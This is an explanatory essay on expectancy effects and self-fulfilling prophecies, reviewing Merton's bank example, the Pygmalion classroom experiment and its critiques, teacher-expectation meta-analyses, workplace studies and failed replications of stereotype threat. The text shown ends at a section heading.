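# How strongly authoritative expectations change human behaviour, and what this means for AI advisors

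## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to cause the outcome it predicts. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but factory workers hear a rumour that it is insolvent, meaning that it cannot cover what it owes, and they queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay every depositor at once, so each withdrawal gives the people further back in the queue a better reason to want their own money. The queue grows, and the bank fails because depositors believed a rumour that was false when it started.

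Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he also named the opposite case, in which a prediction makes its own outcome less likely. He called it a "suicidal prophecy", though it is now more often called a self-defeating prediction. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, give the example of a police force that sends extra patrols to a predicted crime hotspot, and offenders go elsewhere. Psychologists use a broader term, expectancy effect, for any change in a person's behaviour, performance or symptoms caused by their own or someone else's expectations.

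Merton's bank parable has not held up well as history. Three economists collected newspaper reports of more than 3,000 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Their summary on the New York Fed's research blog, *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), reports that 38% of the banks that suffered a run failed, including 63% of the financially weakest tenth and essentially none of the strongest tenth. *Bank Failures* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by the same economists, reports that government examiners recorded the causes of over 2,000 failures and blamed runs or a shortage of cash in fewer than 20, though the Great Depression, the setting of Merton's example, is a partial exception. So rumours mostly brought down banks that were already in trouble. Merton's example shows what a self-fulfilling prophecy is, but it is a poor guide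 to how often one happens. Judging the effect of predictions about people also requires asking how much of the outcome would have happened anyway.

### Four routes from prediction to outcome

A prediction can change what people do only if somebody finds it credible enough to use. King and Mertens point out that people may find it credible for reasons that have little to do with evidence: the predictor has a good reputation, the situation calls for deference, or no other prediction is available. A source has what can be called predictive authority if people believe it can foresee their behaviour. Once people accept a prediction, it can affect the outcome in four ways.

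A prediction about someone may change how other people treat them. A lender who sees a poor credit score charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. This can happen even if the borrower doesn't believe the score or know it exists.

The person's own belief may also produce the predicted outcome by altering effort, attention or bodily response. Merton's example is a student so convinced of failing an exam that they spend their study time worrying. Some of these effects involve no decision. For example, patients who believe they have received morphine can feel less pain after an injection of an inert substance.

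A less familiar route runs through reasoning about what the predictor must already know. Imagine a dinner guest whose host is an old friend and a good judge of appetites. The guest thinks: "She will have guessed that I'd come hungry, so there will be plenty of food." He skips lunch and arrives hungry. Nobody treated him differently beforehand, and the forecast did not work on his confidence or his nerves. He took it as a fact about the world and planned around it. The same kind of reasoning can defeat a prediction, as when a footballer who thinks that the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left shoots to the right. (Some people will also go against a prediction simply to assert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.)

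Some forecasts reach many people at once, and each person's reaction becomes evidence for the next. News that petrol may run short sends drivers out to fill their tanks, and the pumps run dry. The queue at Merton's bank grew in the same way. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) describes an experiment of this kind by Salganik and Watts, who ran a website where visitors could download songs and see how often others had downloaded them. Partway through, the researchers inverted the popularity figures, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The weaker songs then gained downloads and the better ones lost them. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up, so the false figures changed the ranking but did not settle it permanently.

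Real cases often mix these routes. Biggs retells an observation of a street gang in which how well members bowled roughly matched their rank, although some low-ranking members bowled skilfully when alone. If one of them started to do well in company, the others deliberately disrupted his play. He may also have lost concentration because he expected to bowl badly.

### Accuracy and influence

Suppose a teacher expects in September that a girl will do well in mathematics, and by June she has. The teacher may have helped to bring this about by giving her harder problems and more encouragement, or may have judged her correctly from last year's marks. The prediction matches the outcome in both cases, so we cannot tell from the match alone whether the teacher's expectation affected how well she did.

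Biggs tests whether a prediction influenced an outcome by imagining that the belief was different, with everything else the same, and asking whether the outcome would change too. If the girl would have done just as well under a teacher who thought her mediocre, the prediction was accurate but had no influence.

Lee Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, a short review of forty years of classroom research, distinguishes another possibility, bias. A teacher with high hopes for a pupil may mark the same essay more kindly, which changes the grade without changing what the pupil has learned. Teachers' expectations do predict the grades that teachers award better than they predict scores on standardised tests, which somebody else marks. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the link between teachers' ordinary expectations and pupils' later achievement, and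 self-fulfilment for the rest. The estimate depends on statistical adjustment for earlier marks, motivation and background. If a teacher noticed something that the researchers did not measure, the calculation would wrongly count the teacher's insight as influence, so the self-fulfilling share could be even smaller. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, which surveys research on how people judge one another, Jussim (2015) concluded that expectations match reality "primarily because they reflect rather than cause" it.

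Definitions of a self-fulfilling prediction differ. Merton's requires the belief to be false at first, but King and Mertens's does not. They imagine a pupil who succeeds because a hopeful teacher set her challenging work, but who would otherwise have found motivation elsewhere and succeeded anyway. They count this as self-fulfilling, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. Under Biggs's test, it is not self-fulfilling, because the pupil would have succeeded even if the teacher had believed something different. Biggs's test is more practical for measuring how far a predictor moves people, because an experiment can detect influence only where outcomes differ.

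Confusing influence with accuracy leads to what Merton called a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof of having been right all along. King and Mertens stress that a prediction that fulfils itself gives its maker no reason to re-examine it, as a failed one would. Predictors' track records, and so their authority, can therefore grow partly because of their own influence. This is why so much of the useful evidence comes from experiments that assign predictions at random. In the Oak School experiment of the 1960s, for example, researchers told teachers that certain pupils were about to bloom, when those pupils had actually been chosen by lot.

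### Reading the numbers

Most such experiments compare the average of a group that received some prediction with the average of a group that did not. To make results comparable across different tests and scales, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. This gives the effect size *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

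On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an effect of *d* = 0.1 is a gap of 1.5 points between the groups, and *d* = 0.8 is a gap of 12. If we draw one person at random from each group and there is no effect, the person from the group with the favourable prediction scores higher half the time. At *d* = 0.1 that rises to 53 draws out of 100, a change too small to notice without counting, and at *d* = 0.8 it rises to 71. For comparison, Lakens's textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* puts the height difference between young Dutch men and women at about *d* = 2, where the man is taller in 92 pairs out of 100. The chapter gives 0.43 as the median effect in published psychology.

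By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels are a poor guide to importance. WISE's *Effect Sizes Review*, a page for statistics students, notes that the effect of aspirin on heart attacks is below 0.10, but that effect is still well worth having. A tiny effect on each person can also add up when the same prediction reaches millions.

Other studies report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 0.1 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.05 and a share of 0.25%, and *d* = 0.8 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37 and a share of 14%.

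The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the odds ratio, which means little unless one knows how common the outcome was to begin with. If 50 people in 100 vote in one group and 60 in 100 vote in another, the odds of voting are 50 to 50, or 1, in the first group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A rise from 1% to about 1.5% also gives an odds ratio of 1.5, but it affects one person in 200 instead of one in ten.

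### How studies go wrong

Regression to the mean can look like the effect of a hopeful prediction. People with extreme scores usually owe them partly to good or bad luck, which is unlikely to recur to the same degree. Suppose pupils take a test twice, the average is 100 both times, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. Pupils who averaged 80 the first time will average about 86 the second time even if nobody does anything. A tutor who had told them they would improve might take credit for those six points. Comparing them with a control group chosen in the same way but given no prediction avoids this mistake, because the control group's scores will also move towards the average.

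Participants also guess what a study is about. Volunteers who hear that a tablet sharpens the memory may try harder on the memory test, or report feeling sharper, because they think the experimenter wants this. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such behaviour demand characteristics. They cause the most trouble when the outcome is self-reported. Suspicion, by contrast, makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. Biggs cites a caffeine experiment in which the researchers truthfully told one group that their drink contained no caffeine, and a third of that group believed that it did. Because people in experiments half expect a trick, Biggs treats experimental results as a lower bound on what belief can do. That seems right where disbelief is the main problem, but where participants are playing along, the measured effect is too large.

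Publication bias, which arises after the data are collected, is the distortion that matters most for the disputes over expectancy effects. Journals have tended to publish "statistically significant" results, meaning that chance would produce results at least as extreme less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. Null results tend to go unpublished. This causes surprisingly large distortions in the evidence when studies are small.

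Suppose that the true effect of some prediction is *d* = 0.1, and that 100 teams each test it on 20 people who receive the prediction and 20 who do not. With groups this small, chance scatters the results widely, and about a third of the teams will find an effect below −0.2 or above 0.4. To count as significant a result has to reach about 0.64, more than six times the true effect. Roughly five teams get there in the expected direction, all of them by luck. If only those five publish, a reader who averages the literature finds an effect of about 0.8. Larger studies suffer less from the same filter:

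| People in each group | Smallest significant *d* | Teams reaching it in the expected direction | Average *d* those teams publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 5 in 100 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 10 in 100 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 35 in 100 | 0.17 |

The true effect is 0.1 in every row, and no team has cheated or made a mistake. Jussim suspects something like this has happened in research on expectations. In a book chapter also titled *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim notes that published small studies of self-fulfilling prophecies report larger effects than published large ones, and attributes the difference mostly to random noise. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one average, does not fix the problem by itself, because researchers can pool only the studies they find.

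Direct replications and registered reports help more. In a direct replication, researchers repeat an earlier study with the same procedure on new people, preferably many more of them. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before anyone has collected the data, then publishes the result either way. The journal therefore can't favour teams that found an effect by chance, so one large registered report can be better evidence than many small positive studies.

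## Pupils labelled as about to bloom: teachers' expectations

The best-known experiment on expectancy effects began in 1964 in one elementary school in South San Francisco. It grew out of the Harvard psychologist Robert Rosenthal's finding that rats performed better for experimenters who believed the animals came from a bright strain than for those who believed them dull. Rosenthal speculated in an article that children might respond to their teachers in the same way. According to *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015), the article prompted Lenore Jacobson, the school's principal, to write to him and offer to help. They gave the school the pseudonym "Oak School" and published the results in 1968 as *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. The book gave its name to the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better when a teacher or superior comes to expect more of them.

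### What happened at Oak School

In May 1964 the teachers gave their classes the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which supposedly identified children on the verge of an intellectual spurt. It was actually an ordinary IQ test that the teachers were unlikely to recognise. The school had three classes in each of six grades, for fast, medium and slow readers. Rosenthal and Jacobson used a table of random numbers to pick about a fifth of the children, and in the autumn each of the 18 teachers received a list of one to nine names. The treatment consisted only of this list and the explanation that these children's scores pointed to unusual gains in the coming year (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1966, *Teachers' Expectancies*).

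Eight months later all the children took the same IQ test again. Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, give the average gains:

| Grade | "Bloomers": number | "Bloomers": IQ gain | Other pupils: number | Other pupils: IQ gain | Bloomers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
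| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

Both groups improved on average, but the bloomers gained 3.8 points more. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about twice in a hundred experiments. But nearly all of the lead came from the first two grades, which had only 19 bloomers. Nine of those 19 gained at least 20 points, compared with about a fifth of their classmates. From the third grade up, the bloomers had little or no lead.

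### Scores that could not be right

Robert Thorndike, an expert on testing at Columbia University, objected that the test had not worked. On the reasoning half of the test, one class about to enter first grade had averaged an IQ of 31 before the experiment, and all the incoming first-graders together had averaged 58. If these scores were accurate, most first-graders at an ordinary school had a serious intellectual disability. In a passage reprinted in the Shanker Institute's *False Research vs Public Schools* (1971), Thorndike compared the data to a clock that strikes thirteen, which makes people doubt all the earlier strokes too.

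In *Unfinished Pygmalion*, the Stanford psychologist Richard Snow (1969) examined the test scores in detail. The test had no norms below an IQ of 60, so the publisher's conversion tables presumably extrapolated, and children could get the very low scores only by answering at random or consistently wrongly. One child's reasoning IQ over the four testings was 17, 148, 110 and 112. Another's verbal IQ was 183, 166, 221 and 168, on a test whose norms stopped at 160. The teachers had given the tests themselves, and about a fifth of the children tested at the start dropped out of the study. Jussim, reviewing the controversy, adds that five bloomers had very large gains, such as from 18 to 122 and from 113 to 211, and that the bloomers' lead disappears without those five.

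Rosenthal did not accept that any of this invalidated the result, and he made a fair case in a 1971 reply with the statistician Donald Rubin. Because the bloomers were a random sample, a bad test should have been equally bad for both groups, which could obscure a real difference but should not favour the bloomers. On the verbal half of the test, which gave fewer absurd scores, bloomers in the first two grades also gained more than the other pupils, by 14.5 points against 4.5. Rosenthal and Jacobson had worried that teachers might coach their favourites during the retest, so a school administrator from elsewhere, who did not know which children were on the lists, retested three of the classes. The bloomers' lead was, if anything, slightly larger. Regression to the mean does not explain the result in the two lowest-scoring first-grade classes either, because the other pupils there had started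 lower than the bloomers and so should have gained more from it.

Dropping extreme gains from the bloomers alone isn't a fair test either, since it can only lower their average. But random assignment protects against bias much better than it protects against chance when one grade has seven bloomers and the next has twelve. If scores can jump by 90 points, two or three children can change a group's average substantially. Snow also pointed out that the teachers later could not remember the names on the lists and said they had hardly glanced at them. This objection seems to me harder to answer than the strange scores, because it is hard to see how such a faint belief could add 15 points to a six-year-old's IQ.

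Rosenthal and Judy Evans then repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in a small Midwestern town. Bloomers there had no advantage in total IQ or verbal IQ. On the reasoning half of the test, the girls labelled as bloomers at Oak School had gained far more than the other girls, while the boys labelled as bloomers had gained slightly less than the other boys. In the Midwest the pattern reversed, with the bloomer boys ahead and the bloomer girls about ten points behind the girls in the control group. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a footnote, calculated that a reversal so large would almost never happen by chance, and said they had no ready explanation. The simplest explanation is that the reasoning scores were unreliable and that dividing small groups by sex made them more so.

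### Shrinking estimates

By 1978, Rosenthal and Rubin could pool 345 studies of interpersonal expectancy effects from classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. About a third had found a statistically significant effect, and the average effect was a correlation of about 0.3, which reviewers usually convert to a *d* of about 0.7.

Critics took the two-thirds of studies that failed as proof that the effect was unreliable, and defenders replied that chance alone would make only one study in twenty succeed. The defenders were right that expectations had an effect in at least some of the studies. A third of 345 is 115, and to get 115 successes by chance at a rate of one in twenty, researchers would have had to run about 2,300 studies and leave more than 1,900 unreported. (Fewer would be enough if researchers also tried several analyses and reported the best.) But this calculation does not support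 the figure of 0.7, which publication bias would inflate and which covers many situations that have little in common with a school year.

Estimates for schools were lower. Mary Lee Smith's 1980 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.38 on pupils' achievement, across 78 comparisons, and only 0.16 on IQ, across 22. Stephen Raudenbush's *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (1984) combined 18 experiments that measured IQ in ordinary pupils, nearly all with random assignment. The average effect was 0.11, or less than two IQ points. Five of the 18 were significant on their own. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and when Raudenbush gave them more weight, the combined result was no longer distinguishable from zero.

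### How long the teacher had known the pupils

Raudenbush thought that the average of 0.11 obscured differences between the experiments. In an experiment of this kind, the researcher first has to change what the teacher believes, and only then can that belief change the pupil. If the teacher doesn't believe the false information, the experiment hasn't tested whether expectations affect pupils. In one of the failed replications, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve, and some explained that they already knew the children and what they could do.

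So Raudenbush sorted the experiments by how many weeks the teachers had spent with their pupils before the researchers supplied the names. The last column gives each average on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Weeks of contact beforehand | Experiments | Average *d* | In IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

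The number of weeks teachers had already known their pupils accounted for more than half of the variation between experiments. Oak School, where the lists arrived as term began, fits the pattern with an effect of 0.21 by Raudenbush's calculation. So does a much older study by Clifford Pitt, which Rosenthal and Jacobson discuss in their book. Pitt gave teachers IQ scores for fifth-grade boys after secretly adding ten points to some and subtracting ten from others. The teachers had known the boys for nearly two months by then, and the false scores made no difference to the boys' school achievement at the end of the year.

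Teachers' prior acquaintance with pupils also helps explain why the effect varies with age. Among the experiments with little prior contact, Raudenbush found an effect of 0.31 in grades one and two, almost none in grades three to six, and 0.25 in grade seven. Rosenthal and Jacobson had suggested that young children might be easier to influence, but that would not explain the rise in grade seven, since twelve-year-olds are not more malleable than nine-year-olds. By third grade, pupils have a reputation among the school's teachers, which weakens the influence of a researcher's list. In American schools of the time, however, seventh grade was often the first year of junior high, where the teachers had no colleagues who had taught the same children the year before.

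Eighteen experiments are not many, and Raudenbush had formed the hypothesis partly by reading four of them, so the test was not fully independent. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to try harder to convince them. The largest effect, 0.55, came from an experiment in which the school's principal met each teacher individually in the first week to stress the importance of the (falsified) IQ results. Some of the apparent effect of timing may therefore come from a boss vouching for the prediction.

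Raudenbush could also check Thorndike's suspicion that teachers had coached the bloomers through the retest. One experiment had varied whether the tester knew which children were supposed to do well, and found an effect of 0.85 when the tester knew and 0.19 when the tester did not. Across all the experiments with two weeks' contact or less, the gap was smaller, with effects of 0.34 for informed testers and 0.21 for uninformed ones. The 0.21, about three IQ points, is probably the best available estimate of how much an outsider's prediction changes a child's measured IQ when the teacher has no other information about the child, though it is an average of published studies and dissertations, most of them small.

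### Expectations teachers form for themselves

Outside experiments, teachers form their own expectations, mostly from pupils' earlier work rather than from false test results supplied by researchers. To study the effects of these expectations, researchers have to measure them early in the year, follow the pupils to the end of it, and test whether the expectations still predict pupils' outcomes after statistical adjustment.

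Teachers' expectations usually affect pupils' results a little. Jussim tabulated every study of this effect that reported numbers, and the effects ranged from 0 to 0.4, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. An effect of 0.1 means that if a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher for one pupil than for another with the same record, the first pupil finishes the year a tenth of a standard deviation ahead, or 1.5 points on an IQ-type scale. The simple average was 0.17, but weighting the studies by size lowered it to 0.07 because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects (the correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.71).

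More recent data are consistent with this. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) followed 1,026 German first-graders in 64 classes and found that teachers' misjudgements predicted later achievement, even after adjusting for the pupils' starting level.

A small yearly effect could still matter a great deal if it built up. If twelve successive teachers each underestimated a child and lowered the child's achievement by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effects never faded, the child would leave school more than a standard deviation behind. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that the effects are typically small, do not add up much over time or from one teacher to the next, and are more likely to fade than to grow. As in Jussim's other reviews, they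 attributed the link between expectations and achievement more to teachers' accuracy than to their influence, and they left open whether expectations affect intelligence at all.

Their main exception is stigmatised pupils. Some of the largest self-fulfilling effects on record are among African-American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low marks. Jussim also reports stronger effects when pupils have just entered an unfamiliar school and when teachers are slow to revise a first impression. Diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" often have strong effects too, presumably because they seem scientifically credible, although many children given them have been misdiagnosed.

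It is less clear whether expectations mostly help or mostly harm. In the 2007 review, Jussim thought the evidence showed more help than harm, because teachers who expected too much of pupils raised their achievement more than teachers who expected too little lowered it. In the later book chapter, Jussim was less sure, because several other studies had found the reverse. The usual explanation, which fits either result, is that teachers give the pupils they believe in harder material and more chances to master it, and treat them more warmly. These pupils then learn more, partly because they are taught more and partly because they come to care more about school.

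### Do some teachers have much larger effects?

An average effect can be small because most teachers have no effect and a few have a large one. Elisha Babad, Rhona Weinstein and Christine Rubie-Davies have each long studied a version of this idea. Babad had people score drawings with invented details about the child's background, then separated the scorers whose marks followed the stereotype from the rest. Weinstein asked pupils how differently their teacher treated high and low achievers. Rubie-Davies looked for teachers who expected unusually much or little of a whole class. Rubie-Davies and Hattie (2024) reviewed all three programmes in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* and put the average difference between contrasting types of teacher at 0.92 for Babad's work, 0.85 for Weinstein's and 0.87 for Rubie-Davies's own.

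These numbers are several times larger than anything in the previous sections, but they mostly don't measure learning. Many of the 76 comparisons behind them measure how the teachers behaved or what they thought of their pupils. For example, high-expectation teachers gave far more feedback to groups (*d* = 2.18) and thought more highly of their pupils' homes (1.06). When these results are averaged with reading scores, it is unclear what the average means for a pupil.

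Comparisons of achievement show smaller differences. In one of Weinstein's studies, teachers' expectations had an effect of about 0.4 on end-of-year results in classes where pupils reported very unequal treatment, and about zero in classes where they did not. In Rubie-Davies's largest study of achievement, with 31 teachers and 692 pupils, the two sets of classes read about equally well at the start of the year and differed by 0.36 at the end.

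An earlier and more striking result from Rubie-Davies shows why the starting level matters so much. Pupils of six high-expectation teachers outpaced pupils of three low-expectation teachers by 0.97 over a year. But the high-expectation group had started well behind, rising from 3.25 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale, while the low-expectation group went from 4.20 to 4.28. Rubie-Davies classified teachers by comparing their expectations with the class's first results. If a class happened to test badly in the first weeks, a teacher with realistic expectations would therefore be classified as having high ones, and the class would then improve anyway. Rubie-Davies and Hattie acknowledge that some of the older studies, including some of Weinstein's, did not adjust for earlier achievement, so they cannot show whether teachers' expectations influenced pupils' results or just predicted them accurately.

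The larger and better-balanced study avoids most of this problem but has another. Observers found that high-expectation teachers explained new ideas at greater length, asked more open questions and managed behaviour more positively, which makes them better teachers as well as more optimistic ones. Their optimism may be a cause of good teaching or a result of it, so comparing them with other teachers cannot show how much a change of belief alone would do.

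Studies of training programmes have the same problem. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions* (De Boer, Timmermans and Van der Werf, 2018) reviewed 19 attempts to raise teachers' expectations. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) summarises the effect sizes as 0.38 for teachers' expectations and 0.30 for pupils' achievement, though the evaluations varied a lot in rigour. The gain in achievement is useful to schools, but some of the programmes worked by changing how teachers behave in class, so the 0.30 is not the effect of a prediction.

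### Officers and managers

Researchers have also tried the Oak School design on adults. Typically, they pick recruits or employees at random, tell an instructor or manager that these people have high potential, and compare their later performance with everyone else's. McNatt (2000), in *Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management*, pooled 17 studies with 2,874 participants and found an average effect of 1.13. If that were right, a randomly chosen person from the favoured group would outperform a randomly chosen person from the other group 79 times in 100. A second meta-analysis from the same year, based on 13 effect sizes, found an effect of 0.81.

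Both are far above the classroom figures, and part of the gap is probably real. The effects were larger in military settings than in business, and larger where people had started out performing badly or with little expected of them. A training officer controls most of a recruit's day and often first meets the recruits when the course begins, which is when Raudenbush would expect a label to work best. People who faced low expectations also have more to gain from higher ones than a promising seven-year-old does.

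Other parts of the gap probably come from the measurements. McNatt's studies used exam scores, physical output and performance appraisals. If the officer who received the false information also writes the appraisal, a better appraisal may mean only that the officer's opinion has changed, just as a hopeful teacher may mark an essay kindly. Group training is another problem. If twenty recruits share a good instructor, all twenty do better, so a study of several hundred recruits may in effect compare a dozen instructors. Neither average should be applied to ordinary office work, where the evidence is thin. In *Boundary conditions of the Galatea effect* (2004), McNatt and Judge could still describe their field experiment in business, which gave professionals a message meant to raise their expectations of themselves, as the first to test how such a message affects actual job performance when it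 is neither fictitious nor part of a training course.

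## Negative stereotypes and test scores

Low expectations can also come from a stereotype rather than from a particular teacher or manager. A Black American student taking a hard verbal test, or a woman taking a hard mathematics test, usually knows the stereotype about how people like her will do. In *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, Steele and Aronson (1995) argued that this knowledge can be enough to lower a person's score. They defined stereotype threat as being at risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. It can affect someone who doesn't believe the stereotype but knows that other people might, and that a poor result would seem to prove them right.

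A stereotype is a claim about a whole group that a test-taker has to apply to herself, and it has no identifiable author whose record she could check. Nobody predicts how she in particular will do, whereas the teachers at Oak School received a list of named children. Steele and Aronson's first experiment did include a forecast, but every participant heard the same one, that the test was very difficult and they should not expect to get many questions right. So even if stereotype threat had no effect on scores, a personal forecast from a source she trusts might still have one. Teachers' expectations have larger effects on stigmatised pupils, but this doesn't show that a forecast alone would change scores, because teachers also decide what those pupils get to learn.

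### The Stanford experiments

In the first experiment, 114 Black and White Stanford undergraduates spent 30 minutes on verbal questions, most of which only about 30% of earlier test-takers had answered correctly. Steele and Aronson told one group that the test was a genuine measure of their verbal abilities and limitations. They told a second group that it was for studying how people solve problems, and they told a third group the same but also asked them to treat the test as a challenge. Black students in the first group did worse than White students in that group and worse than Black students in the other two.

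The theory, however, predicts that the description will matter more to Black students than to White students. When Steele and Aronson tested for that difference across all three groups, the result was not significant (*p* was about 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 19 times in 100). Leaving out the challenge group lowered *p* to about 0.08, still above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

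They therefore ran a second experiment with 20 Black and 20 White women, ten for each combination of race and description. This time the difference was significant. Black women who thought the test measured ability finished about 12 questions, while those who had read the other description finished 18 or 19. The first group also spent longer on each of the first five questions, 94 seconds compared with 71. The gap in correct answers between these two groups of ten was a *d* of roughly 1.1. With groups that small, a gap has to reach about 0.9 to be significant, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

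Two more experiments looked at whether the students were thinking about race. In one, students expecting a test completed words such as "_ _ C E", which can become "RACE". Black students who expected a test of ability produced more words connected with the stereotype, and tried to distance themselves from it when describing their tastes. In the other, a reminder of race lowered Black students' scores even when nobody had called the test a measure of ability.

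Steele and Aronson found that removing the threat eliminated the difference in test scores between Black and White students with the same score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. They had adjusted the test scores for each student's SAT result. Black students' average SAT score was 40 points lower than White students' in the first experiment and 52 points lower in the second, and this gap remained. The findings are popularly described as showing that race differences disappeared once the threat was gone. Heterodox Academy criticises this reading, and the paper does not support it.

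The adjustment also matters for later research, much of it on women and mathematics. Stoet and Geary (2012) reviewed the experiments that could have repeated the first finding of a threat effect on women's mathematics scores. About 55% of the articles reported finding the effect, but half of these had adjusted the results for earlier mathematics scores. Of the experiments without that adjustment, only 30% found the effect.

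### How worry could lower a score

Steele and Aronson suggested several ways the threat might lower scores. A student might become too tense to notice useful cues, or too cautious, or might expect to fail and stop trying. The best-known account involves working memory, which holds the information a person is using at a given moment. On this account, something reminds the student of the stereotype. The student then gets stuck on a hard question, which makes the stereotype feel relevant, and starts to worry. Worrying and trying to suppress the worry both take up working memory, which leaves less for the question.

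If this account is right, the effect should appear on hard tests, because easy questions leave working memory to spare, and should be strongest in people who care about the subject. On an easy test, the threat might improve scores by making people more determined to prove the stereotype wrong.

The direct evidence for the worry is weaker than one would expect. Steele and Aronson asked participants about distracting thoughts in both main experiments and about anxiety in the second, and found no differences between the groups. They suggested that their questionnaires may have been insensitive or given too late. Later results are mixed. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2018) cites work that found higher blood pressure and skin conductance in women under threat, along with studies in which anxiety did not explain the effect. In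 two experiments described in PsyPost's *Study fails to find any evidence of stereotype threat*, Charlotte Pennington and colleagues found no effect of the threat on women's mathematics or on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a distracting response.

### Larger tests with girls and women

In earlier meta-analyses, the average effect of stereotype threat on women's mathematics scores was between 0.24 and 0.48, and in a separate one for schoolgirls it was 0.22. The individual studies were mostly small, and there were signs of publication bias, so Flore and colleagues planned a registered report in Dutch secondary schools. They tried to make the effect as likely as possible to appear by choosing average to high-achieving classes, testing girls in the same room as boys, and announcing a penalty for wrong answers, as in many important exams.

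The experiment included 2,064 pupils aged 13 and 14, who had 20 minutes to answer 20 mathematics questions. Within each class, pupils were randomly assigned to read one of two introductions. One said that boys and girls had not performed equally well on this test in the past, and the other said that they had. Girls who read the first version did no worse than girls who read the second. The first version also made no difference for girls who cared more about mathematics, identified more strongly as girls or were more anxious about the subject, or to girls' results on the harder half of the questions.

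This result has two limitations. The threatening introduction never said which sex had done better, so a girl who had not absorbed the stereotype might have assumed that girls had. Flore and colleagues also planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, so their result is strong evidence against the older estimates but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.1.

In 2005, Johns, Schmader and Martens reported that women did worse on a mathematics test when it was presented as a measure of sex differences, and that changing the instructions removed this effect. They estimated the effect at *d* = −0.82, from only 45 women. Stoevenbelt, Flore, Wicherts and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with advice and original materials from Schmader. The first version of their report covered eight replications and 1,502 students. The estimated effect among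 women, based on 822 participants, was *d* = −0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14).

A later version adds a ninth replication, for a total of 1,709 students, and reaches the same conclusion, according to *Стереотипы не влияют на женскую успешность в математике?*, a Russian commentary that quotes it at length. De Boer (2025), in *De rol van domeinidentificatie in de relatie tussen stereotiepe bedreiging en wiskundeprestaties*, a Dutch thesis based on the larger data set, describes the procedure. Students in the United States, Germany, Slovakia, Austria and the Netherlands sat in groups of five to ten and heard a recorded male voice introduce the test. Some groups heard that the test measured sex differences in mathematical ability, and others that it was a problem-solving exercise. The remaining groups heard an explanation of stereotype threat, including that any anxiety they felt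 might come from the stereotype rather than a lack of ability.

The women under threat averaged 7.02 out of 30, and the other women averaged 6.79. The difference, about 0.05 standard deviations, is the opposite of what the theory predicts and well within the range expected by chance. De Boer also found that the threat had no greater effect on women who cared about mathematics.

Stoevenbelt and colleagues wrote new tests for the replication and acknowledge that these may not have been difficult enough to produce the effect. The scores make that hard to believe. Each question had five options, so a student who guessed every answer would average 6 out of 30. It is more plausible that the test was too hard, or too long for the 20 minutes allowed, since many students did not finish it. Women already scoring near the bottom would then have had little room to do worse. But men still outscored women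 by 0.37, so the test could detect a moderate difference between groups.

Attempts to repeat related findings have also failed. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* found that reminding Asian women of identities linked to stereotypes about mathematics did not change their scores. *Does Stereotype Threat Contribute to the Political Knowledge Gender Gap?* reproduced the finding that men score higher on questions about politics, but found no sign that stereotype threat caused the difference.

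### Black students and real exams

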